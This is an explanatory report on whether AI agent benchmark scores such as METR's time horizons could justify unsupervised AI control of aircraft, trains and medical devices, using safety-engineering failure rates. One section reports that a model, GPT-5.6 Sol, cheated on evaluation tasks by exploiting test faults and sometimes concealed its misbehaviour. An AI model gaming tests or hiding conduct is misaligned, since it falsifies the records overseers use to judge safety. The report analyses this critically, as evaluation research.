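# Evidence for granting AI systems unsupervised control in aviation, rail and medical devices

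## The question and the terms in which safety is measured

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Evaluators score them mainly on whether they finish the task. One widely cited score is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes for leading models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed at a given rate. METR reports time horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%.

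The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s guidance for airliner design, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets the limit for a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system on the order of once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 114,000 years to reach that total.

Can a high enough score on a measure like METR's justify letting an AI system control an aircraft, a train or a medical device unsupervised? METR's scores and the FAA's limit use different units and concern different events. METR counts unfinished tasks, while the FAA's limit applies to failures that kill several people. Comparing them requires some terms from safety engineering.

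### Advice, supervision and unsupervised control

An advisory system leaves the action to a person, as when software marks a suspicious patch on a scan and a doctor decides what to do. In supervised automation, the system acts while a person watches and has the duty and the means to step in, as pilots do when the autopilot is flying. Control is unsupervised when the system acts and nobody relies on a person to notice and correct its errors in time.

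The most important term is "unsupervised control". A train's control is unsupervised if staff learn of an error only after the train has passed a stop signal, even if the train is full of passengers and a control room records its every movement.

Some regulators quantify the supervisor's contribution to safety. In its guidance on control systems for hazardous industrial plants, HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action one time in ten when action is needed. It accepts a figure of one in a hundred where the designers have taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. By those figures, a person stops 90 to 99% of the failures that reach them, so removing the person would make accidents ten to a hundred times as frequent unless the machine's failure rate fell by the same factor.

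These figures are for plant operators and apply only loosely to a cockpit. The FAA does not consider it feasible at present to calculate the probability of crew error. Instead, it asks the manufacturer to verify that the crew will recognise the warning and can reasonably be expected to act on it in time. If so, the safety analysis may assume that the crew makes the correction.

### Failure per hour and failure per demand

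A smoke alarm may hang on a ceiling for ten years and be needed on one night. Engineers therefore state its dependability as a probability of failure per demand, which is the chance that it fails when it is needed. A system that steers an aircraft works continuously, and a failure at any moment can do harm, so engineers use the frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

The general standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, uses both measures. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical technology, based it on safety functions, each of which is one defined protective action. One example, from an IEC overview (2022), is opening a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar. Each safety function receives a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable it must be, with 4 the strictest. The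 term "SIL 4 computer" is only shorthand, because the grade applies to the function.

Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) and a university text by Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, both summarize the standard and give the same bands. The per-demand column applies to functions that act about once a year at most, and the per-hour column to those that act more often or continuously.

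| SIL | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

Multiplying the probability of failure per demand by the number of demands in a period gives the expected number of failures in that period. Lundteigen gives the example of a SIL 2 function that fails once in 200 demands. If a demand comes once a year, the function fails to prevent a dangerous event about once in 200 years.

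The same multiplication gives a much worse result for a system that makes decisions often. Suppose a controller makes ten safety-critical decisions an hour and gets one in 100,000 wrong, the best figure in the per-demand column. It then fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, which is ten times too often for even the lowest grade in the per-hour column.

An agent's score counts successes per attempt, so it has the form of a per-demand figure. At its 80% time horizon, an agent fails one attempt in five, which is twice the upper limit of the SIL 1 band. SIL 4 would require success on more than 99.99% of attempts.

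This comparison is crude because failing to finish a task is often harmless, and a system may do something dangerous while completing one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of average success rates, which give a formatting slip the same weight as deleting files.

The grades are a legal or customary measure of safety in only some industries. Many railway signalling functions meet SIL 4, according to Lundteigen. Aviation has its own scheme, and IEC 61508 does not apply to medical equipment that complies with the separate IEC 60601 series.

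### Severity, operating domain and safe state

A hazard is a dangerous state of the system, such as a train passing a stop signal. The risk it poses depends on how often it leads to harm and on how bad the harm is, so regulators sort failures into severity classes and demand that the worse ones be rarer. The FAA has five classes:

- No safety effect: at most an inconvenience to passengers or cabin crew.
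- Minor: a slight loss of safety margin, which the crew can handle easily.
- Major: a significant loss of margin or rise in the crew's workload, possibly with injuries.
- Hazardous: a large loss of margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew.
- Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

Nearly all of these definitions refer to the crew. A failure counts as minor partly because the crew's response to it is "well within their capabilities". Without a crew, some failures that are minor today would be classed as more severe unless the system itself could make the same response. Unsupervised control therefore places greater demands on a system, because no human is there to back it up and more of its failures fall into the classes that must be rare.

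Failure figures also hold only under stated conditions, so a failure rate measured in clear weather is no evidence of how a system performs in icing conditions. The operating domain of a system is the set of conditions (routes, weather, patients, tasks) for which a regulator has approved it. An airliner's flight manual sets out its normal limits, and the FAA expects equipment to operate in conditions no harsher than those for which the manufacturer qualified it.

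When a system leaves its domain or detects a fault, the outcome depends heavily on whether it has a safe state, a condition it can fall back to without harm. HSE distinguishes protective actions that only shut something off, such as cutting the power, from those that must keep working, such as emergency cooling. A train can usually stop, but an airliner in flight has to land safely, and someone or something has to control the landing. An insulin pump falls in between, because switching it off ends the danger of an overdose but leaves the wearer without insulin.

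### Why a low failure rate is rarely a measured one

For hardware that wears out, engineers can come fairly close to reading the SIL table as a list of test results, because they have failure data on valves and sensors. Software is different because it does not wear out. Its faults are systematic, meaning they come from mistakes in specification, design or maintenance and appear whenever the circumstances that trigger them arise.

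The IEC (2010) standard states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". A developer may still claim the failure figure for a grade if they have met all of that grade's requirements. This kind of evidence, called development assurance, shows that a team specified, built and checked a design to a set level of rigour. The FAA accepts it for complex systems, where exhaustive testing is impractical or nobody can list all the states the system might enter.

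A test that checks a system against its specification will not reveal what the specification left out, which is also a practical reason to look beyond tests. The IEC overview cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which traced 44% of them to the specification.

The usual way to combine such evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It identifies the hazards and the operating domain, and gives reasons to believe that each hazard is rare enough or that the system will reach a safe state before the hazard causes harm. A benchmark score could be one piece of evidence in a safety case, but it is harder to say how much of the argument it could support.

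### The inference in five steps

Someone who wants to go from an agent's score to unsupervised control has to rely on these five claims:

1. The score is sound: it measures what an agent can do on the tasks in the test.
2. It transfers from software work to flying, running trains or treating patients.
3. It extends from common failures to rare ones.
4. Failures are independent of one another.
5. The system, or something around it, can recover from a failure before harm follows.

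The last two claims, independence and recovery, matter because test scores are nowhere near showing that an AI system fails dangerously less than once in a billion hours. A realistic argument therefore has to multiply together modest figures for several copies of the system, or for a system and a backup, where each catches most of what the others miss. This multiplication is valid only if the claims of independence and recovery hold.

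Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the soundness of the time-horizon scale by reanalysing METR's data on 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. He found that equal steps on the scale are not equally hard. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues is also relevant to the scale's soundness because it measures reliability separately from success.

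METR itself gives reason to doubt that its time-horizon results apply to other kinds of work. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a press summary of METR's November update, reports that models are also weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. Medical devices offer the most direct test of this claim, because in that field AI systems already diagnose, set doses or renew prescriptions, and evidence can come from patients.

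Extending the measurements to rare failures is a statistical problem. METR publishes no time horizon for 99% success because it would need many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Two bodies of work test how far estimates can go beyond what METR publishes. Researchers have tried to estimate rare failures from task-length data, and developers of flight software and driverless cars have tried to prove safety through testing and operation.

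Redundant sensors reduce risk much less when their failures are not independent. *SIL Calculations* (2024), from The 61508 Association, gives an example with three pressure sensors, any two of which can trigger a shutdown. By the association's formulas, a single sensor would fail at about one demand in 450, and three sensors with fully independent failures would fail at one in 50,000. But the association assumes that 10% of failures have a common cause, meaning that one cause defeats several sensors at once, and this raises the three-sensor figure to about one in 4,200. Common causes then account for over nine-tenths of the remaining risk, so adding more sensors of the same type would do little to reduce it.

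Copies of one AI model share their training and presumably most of their blind spots, so the share of their failures that have a common cause is likely to be well above 10%. When approving aircraft, the FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and it allows no single failure to be catastrophic.

Recovery depends on coverage, the share of failures that a person or a device detects and corrects before they cause harm. Approval of the Boeing 737 MAX rested on an assumption about how pilots would respond to a fault, and that assumption proved wrong. Conditions for recovery are most favourable in driverless trains, because a train can stop. Recovery is harder in automated insulin dosing, because the fallback is safe only for a while.

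## METR's time horizon: what a task-length score measures

Whether an agent's score supports giving it unsupervised control depends first on how the score is measured. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon because it was unclear what ordinary benchmark results meant for real work. The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, on the assumption that longer tasks are harder.

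### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks. Version 1.1, released in January 2026, has 228. A short task might be to write a single function, while the longest would take a person about 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR then finds out how long the tasks take people. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. Fithian and Drew Nguyen, who reanalysed the data, put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timing and relied on an expert's estimate.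 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the rest rely on estimates.

Next, the agent attempts every task six times, within limits on time and on how much text it may produce. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and METR normally counts those as failures.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. METR uses a logistic curve:

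ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and p is the agent's chance of success, so p / (1 − p) is its odds of success. α is higher for more capable agents, and β sets how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, and the 80% time horizon is the task length at which they are 4 to 1.

If an agent has even odds of success on two-hour tasks, and its odds halve each time the task length doubles, then its odds are 2 to 1 on one-hour tasks and 4 to 1 on half-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is two hours, and its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes.

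A time horizon also depends on the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. When METR moved its tests to a new system in January 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks in both the old and new systems. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in the old system to 6.0 in the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Most of the differences between the systems could be due to chance, but METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old one. A time horizon therefore describes a model in a particular setup, and a company that changed the setup after a test could not assume that the result still applied.

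### From one hour to a working week

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, slightly more than tripling each year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models at the time, had a 50% time horizon of just under an hour.

Growth has been faster since then, though the measured pace depends on which tasks METR uses. For version 1.1 of its task suite, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and added 73. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, mostly because of the new tasks, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The doubling time since 2023 is 131 days with the new suite and 165 with the old one.

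Agents soon became too capable for the new suite as well. In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, advised against taking the 12 hours literally because the suite had too few very long tasks and the model could already do most of them. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

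Kinniment and colleagues published the current version on 20 November 2026. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Citing the news outlet The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can finish now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year.

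This is very fast growth in the difficulty of tasks agents can do, but it is easy to mistake for growth in reliability. By definition, an agent fails half of its attempts at tasks as long as its 50% time horizon, whether that horizon is one hour or forty. Agents do get better at tasks of any fixed length as their horizons grow, but neither the 50% nor the 80% time horizon directly measures how quickly their last few failures on short tasks disappear.

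For the November update, METR also tested models on work in which success is harder to check. It asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A year ago, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, but it rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

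One likely reason for the gap is how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, works best where a computer can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. Controlling a vehicle involves some work that is easy to check and some that isn't. A simulator can score whether an aircraft held its altitude, but it is much harder to score a decision to divert because of a sick passenger and worsening weather.

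### What METR says the number leaves out

METR stresses that the hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is for people. A time horizon of 40 hours therefore does not mean that an agent can work for 40 hours on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps, so even a very long time horizon may be based on fairly short runs.

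METR does not add short tasks together to make a long one. It would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

Much of running a train or flying an airliner is closer to the mathematics problems, because it consists of fairly easy decisions, repeated for hours, nearly all of which have to be right. A long time horizon is some evidence that an agent could work through a complicated emergency, but very weak evidence that it would make the same routine decision correctly 100,000 times in a row.

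METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take skilled people who are new to the project. Someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner, so a two-hour time horizon corresponds to less than two hours of that person's work. An AI system that replaced pilots, train drivers or intensive-care nurses would have to match people who know their equipment and procedures well.

METR also describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work. The tasks are self-contained, have clear goals, and can be scored by a program. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original study. In later work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically.

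Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a poor predictor of whether an AI system will succeed at it. METR expects time horizons to differ greatly between fields, but this still assumes that each field has a meaningful one. Fithian and Nguyen point to METR's own attempt to extend the method to understanding video, where human time predicted success poorly. They also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same weakness across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. This is a serious problem for transport, because driving a train or landing an aircraft relies heavily on perception. If human time does not predict success at those jobs, nobody can convert a software time horizon into one for them.

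METR publishes no time horizon at 99% success, and the number of tasks it would need is only one reason. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. In addition, if three of the 228 tasks were impossible because of mistakes in their instructions or scoring, even a perfect agent would score below 99%. Such mistakes are common. When METR revised its first suite, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on.

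The 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at very similar rates, so METR thinks the missing time horizons, those for higher success rates, are probably growing at a similar rate too. This is a reasonable guess about growth, but it doesn't show how short those time horizons are today. Even a 99% success rate would be low by the standards of safety engineering, where one failure in 100 demands is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, the two lowest grades.

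### One model, three time horizons

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a model's score can depend on the definition of success. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same agent software.

METR worked out the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

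| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | METR gives none |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Its upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

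Cheating would matter to a regulator more because it can hide failures than because it slightly changes a benchmark score. Safety engineers usually estimate how often a system fails from records of its failures. If a system can meet the measured criterion while breaking the rules the criterion was meant to enforce, some of its failures will be recorded as successes. In METR's tests, human reviewers examined suspicious runs afterwards. With unsupervised control, such a review would come too late to prevent harm, though it could help prevent a repeat.

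METR also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol had sometimes concealed misbehaviour. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught these incidents and that OpenAI had told METR about them. But METR has only limited independence in such work. It carried out the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI had to approve the published text, and METR itself cautions against treating the result as formal oversight.

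### Does the scale hold up?

Two reanalyses in late 2026 tested different parts of METR's method. The simpler one, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026), recalculated the results to include uncertainty in the human times, which METR's calculation treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The time horizons themselves were much less stable. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for the failed attempts raised time horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR's timings were systematically off by as much as individual people differ from one another, time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time as well, but ErnestScribbler could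 not test this.

In the other reanalysis, Fithian and Nguyen found that equal steps on METR's scale do not add equal difficulty. METR's formula assumes that they do, since every doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, β. Fithian and Nguyen replaced the formula's straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend where the data require it. Their fuller model also gives each task its own difficulty, so two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

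They found that the curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI system than one that takes 3. To check whether the new curve also predicted results better on tasks it had not been fitted to, they fitted each model on four-fifths of the groups of related tasks and tested its predictions on the rest. Both of their models predicted better than METR's formula on all 12 measures.

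The reanalysis does not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. It does weaken the case for treating time horizon as an even scale of ability, and the scale may also be uneven for very long tasks. METR's latest tasks are much longer than those Fithian and Nguyen studied, and Fithian and Nguyen see no reason in principle why the near-straight relationship between task length and difficulty should continue. If difficulty again barely rises with length among very long tasks, a small gain in ability would look like a large one.

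The researchers found that when one AI system attempted the same task repeatedly, its runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if METR's curve gave the right chance of success for every task and the runs were independent. Part of the reason for the gap is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so an agent tends to pass some every time and fail others every time. A second attempt by the same model will therefore often fail where the first one did, and a designer who relied on it as a backup would get much less protection than the model's average score suggests.

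### From benchmark tasks to delegated work

Researchers at AI companies now give agents real tasks every day, which makes it possible to check whether benchmark results transfer to ordinary work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

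Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's data, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI counts these tasks as successes, which is sensible for a research company. For unsupervised control, they would have to count as failures unless the agent could have recovered without the person.

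OpenAI published more data in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help. That suggests a 50% time horizon of perhaps two or three hours for delegated work, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks. The two figures may come from different models, but that alone would not explain a gap of more than tenfold.

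Success also varied widely between kinds of work, which the overall figure doesn't show. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on the training runs of other models. They failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a model once it is trained. Both are technical jobs at a single company, but success at one would be a poor guide to success at the other. This is why safety approvals specify an operating domain.

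In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such internal data with benchmark results at 80% success. He used figures from OpenAI and from Google, which published its own in the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. For the benchmark results, he converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR-style time horizons. The ECI, produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score.

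For the same models, the converted time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal measurement and 41 times Google's. Naam also estimated an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal time horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

These short times are more relevant to safety than the large ratios. Agents at two leading AI companies failed roughly one in five tasks that would take a person about ten minutes. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain this, since the same agents completed almost half of the tasks that were more than ten times as long. Some of the failures probably come from the ways delegated work differs from a benchmark, such as unclear instructions, missing context or goals that are hard to check.

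Naam responds to three of the objections to his comparison, one of which is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. Converting one index into another adds error, particularly because the ECI has no natural unit such as hours, but the conversion would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 30 to remove the gap.

Even a large lead by Anthropic over OpenAI and Google would not change Naam's ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each of those two companies' models with their own converted scores. Anthropic's agents may well do better on real work, since Naam had little data from the company, which has not published comparable figures.

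The third objection, that some of the tasks people assign are impossible, is stronger. If 10% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible at every length, no agent could have an 80% time horizon. Researchers may also step in to save time when an agent would have succeeded on its own. Both effects make internal time horizons understate the agents' ability, and the published success rates do not show by how much.

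Internal time horizons of 9 and 12 minutes fall in the middle of the flat stretch that Fithian and Nguyen found, which suggests another reason for caution. If delegated tasks follow the same pattern as METR's, a slightly better agent might have an 80% time horizon of 30 minutes, and Naam's ratios would shrink by more than half. The benchmark-derived figures for the same models would still be more than ten times as high.

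The objections therefore reduce the gap by an unknown amount but give little reason to think it is an illusion. Epoch AI's own trial also suggests that the gap is real. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

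All of this evidence comes from research and office work, much of it close to the software tasks that METR uses. Anyone applying a time horizon to a cockpit or an insulin pump would have to allow for a drop at least as large, and would have no internal data from those fields to estimate its size.

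## From half the time to nearly always: estimating rare failures from task-length data

METR publishes time horizons for 50% and 80% success. A safety case would need figures for 99.99% or better, and nobody has measured those. Without far larger tests, the only way to estimate them is to assume a formula for how success declines with task length, fit it to tasks an agent fails fairly often, and extrapolate to tasks it almost never fails. Most of the debate concerns three formulas, which give similar results for common failures but very different ones for rare failures.

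### A constant failure rate

The simplest formula comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Ord, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting in minutes of human work. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% time horizon. Radioactive decay follows the same formula, so Ord calls T the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes 70% of one-day tasks would complete 49% of two-day tasks.

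The formula follows if a task is a chain of steps, any of which can end the attempt, and if the chance of failing at each step does not depend on the steps before it. Longer tasks have more steps and so more chances to fail. On this model, splitting a 60-minute task into six consecutive 10-minute tasks does not change the overall risk of failure. If the model is right, it suggests that agents are poor at recovering from their own mistakes, since an error at any step usually makes the whole task fail.

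T determines every other time horizon. The 80% time horizon is about a third of T, the 90% time horizon a seventh and the 99% time horizon a seventieth. Each further nine (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) divides the time horizon by ten. At the pace of growth that Faisal reports, AI systems would therefore take about a year to gain each extra nine on tasks of a given length.

The early evidence was encouraging but limited. METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% time horizon at 15 minutes. Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, well within the margin of error. The formula fitted people less well. They completed about half of the 90-minute tasks. At a constant failure rate they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the data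 may mix people of different ability. The dispute about AI agents now centres on much the same two explanations.

### A failure rate that falls during the task

Ord gave up the constant rate within a year. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), whose title uses the statistical name for failure rates, he accepted a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

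S(t) = exp(−(λt)^κ)

Here λ sets how quickly failures build up overall, and κ is the shape parameter. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second. If κ is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for machine parts that wear out.

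Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. A Weibull curve always fits at least as well as a constant rate because it has an extra parameter, so a better fit alone would not have persuaded Ord. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. κ had also changed little as models improved over the years. Their progress had come from changes in λ, which lower the failure rate by the same factor throughout a task.

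If the 50% time horizon stays the same, a failure rate that falls during a task has to start higher than a constant one. This makes failure less likely on tasks longer than that horizon but more likely on shorter ones, which make up most of routine control. For an agent with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, the 99% time horizon is about 10 minutes at a constant rate but only 37 seconds if κ is 0.6.

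### Why the data cannot choose between the curves

METR's own logistic curve, written in the same style, is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls around the 50% time horizon. By Ord's account, it fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull curve does. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) compared its curve with eleven alternatives. It left out one family of related tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked its predictions for the missing family. The Weibull and logistic curves did about equally well.

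The two curves make very different predictions about rare failures. According to Ord, the 99% time horizon is 20 times as long on the logistic curve as on the Weibull curve. He slightly favours the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but his main conclusion is that 99% time horizons are "deeply uncertain".

The reason is how the curves behave on very short tasks, where the logistic chance of failure is close to (t/T)^b and the Weibull chance is close to 0.69 × (t/T)^κ. For the two curves to match where most of the data lie, b has to be larger than κ. The logistic chance of failure then shrinks faster as tasks get shorter, so the ratio between the two chances keeps growing. Results from tasks an agent fails half the time give almost no information about which exponent holds for tasks it fails once in 10,000.

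Only tests on very easy tasks could distinguish the two curves, and they would need far more tasks than METR's 228. If an agent fails one easy task in 10,000, a test with 10,000 such tasks will produce about one failure, which is far too few to compare the curves. Distinguishing them at that failure rate would take at least 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

Both curves may also be wrong for very short tasks. They assume that failures disappear as tasks become trivially short, but METR has found that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. One of METR's alternative curves therefore caps success at 99.5%, an illustrative figure loosely based on research suggesting that people get one trivial task in 100 or 200 wrong. The capped curve predicted the missing results about as well as the ordinary one. If there is a cap, at whatever level, no time horizon is long enough to bring success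 above it. Safety would then depend on raising the cap, which METR's time horizons don't track.

These odd failures also distort the published figures. When METR counted every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the fitted curve became steeper, and the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though it now had more successes. The model's 80% time horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

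### A worked example

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, and METR's note implies an 80% time horizon of a little over an hour, taken here as 70 minutes. Ord's formula has only one adjustable parameter, so if it is set to match the 12-hour figure, it can't also match the 70-minute one. The Weibull and logistic curves can match both.

For the Weibull curve, (λt)^κ must equal 0.693 at 720 minutes (for 50% success) and 0.223 at 70 minutes (for 80%). Dividing the first value by the second gives (720/70)^κ = 3.11, so κ is about 0.49. For the logistic curve, the same two points give b as about 0.59.

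| | Constant rate | Weibull | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on one-hour tasks | 5.6% | 18.7% | 18.6% |
| 80% time horizon | 3.9 hours | 70 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 99% time horizon | 10 minutes | 7 seconds | 19 seconds |
| 99.9% time horizon | 1 minute | 0.06 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

The constant-rate curve is clearly too optimistic for this model. It gives an 80% time horizon more than three times as long as the measured one, and predicts less than a third as many failures on one-hour tasks as the other curves. The Weibull and logistic curves predict almost the same failure rate on one-hour tasks, but their 99% time horizons differ nearly threefold. Ord's 20-fold gap is larger because he fitted each curve separately to all the data, so his curves need not agree at 80%. At 99.9%, the time horizons are too short for a person to complete any task at a keyboard.

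The value of κ is uncertain. METR estimates that about a fifth of the expert guesses at task length are off by more than a factor of four. Such errors flatten the fitted curve because they place some hard tasks among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones. Very tentatively, METR suggests that correcting for them might lower the 50% time horizons of leading models by 30% and raise their 80% time horizons by 20%. For Claude Opus 4.6, that would raise κ from 0.49 to 0.63. Much of the apparent fall in the failure rate could therefore come from errors in the estimated task lengths.

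### One failure in a billion

The FAA's limit for catastrophic failures is on the order of one per billion flight hours. Suppose an hour of flight is like a one-hour task. How long would an agent's 50% time horizon have to be for it to fail only one such task in a billion?

If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing a one-hour task and its failure rate is constant, the task length at which it succeeds half the time would be 10⁹ × 0.693, or about 7 × 10⁸ hours. A person working day and night would need about 79,000 years to finish such a task. With a Weibull shape parameter κ of 0.6, the length would be (0.693 × 10⁹)^(1/0.6), or about 5 × 10¹⁴ hours, which is roughly 60 billion years.

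Exponential growth makes even these numbers look reachable. Starting from 12 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, reaching the constant-rate figure would take 26 doublings, or about 8 years. Reaching the Weibull figure would take 45 doublings, or about 14 years, and with the κ of 0.49 from the worked example it would take 57 doublings, or about 17 years. Starting from a working week, the level that recent models have reached, shortens each estimate by about two doublings, or half a year.

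These dates are not forecasts, because they assume that the trend continues for decades' worth of doublings at the earlier pace, κ stays constant, and there is no cap on success. They also use the time horizon for software tasks. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model uses a computer by looking at the screen. Starting from those shorter horizons would add five to seven doublings, or about two years.

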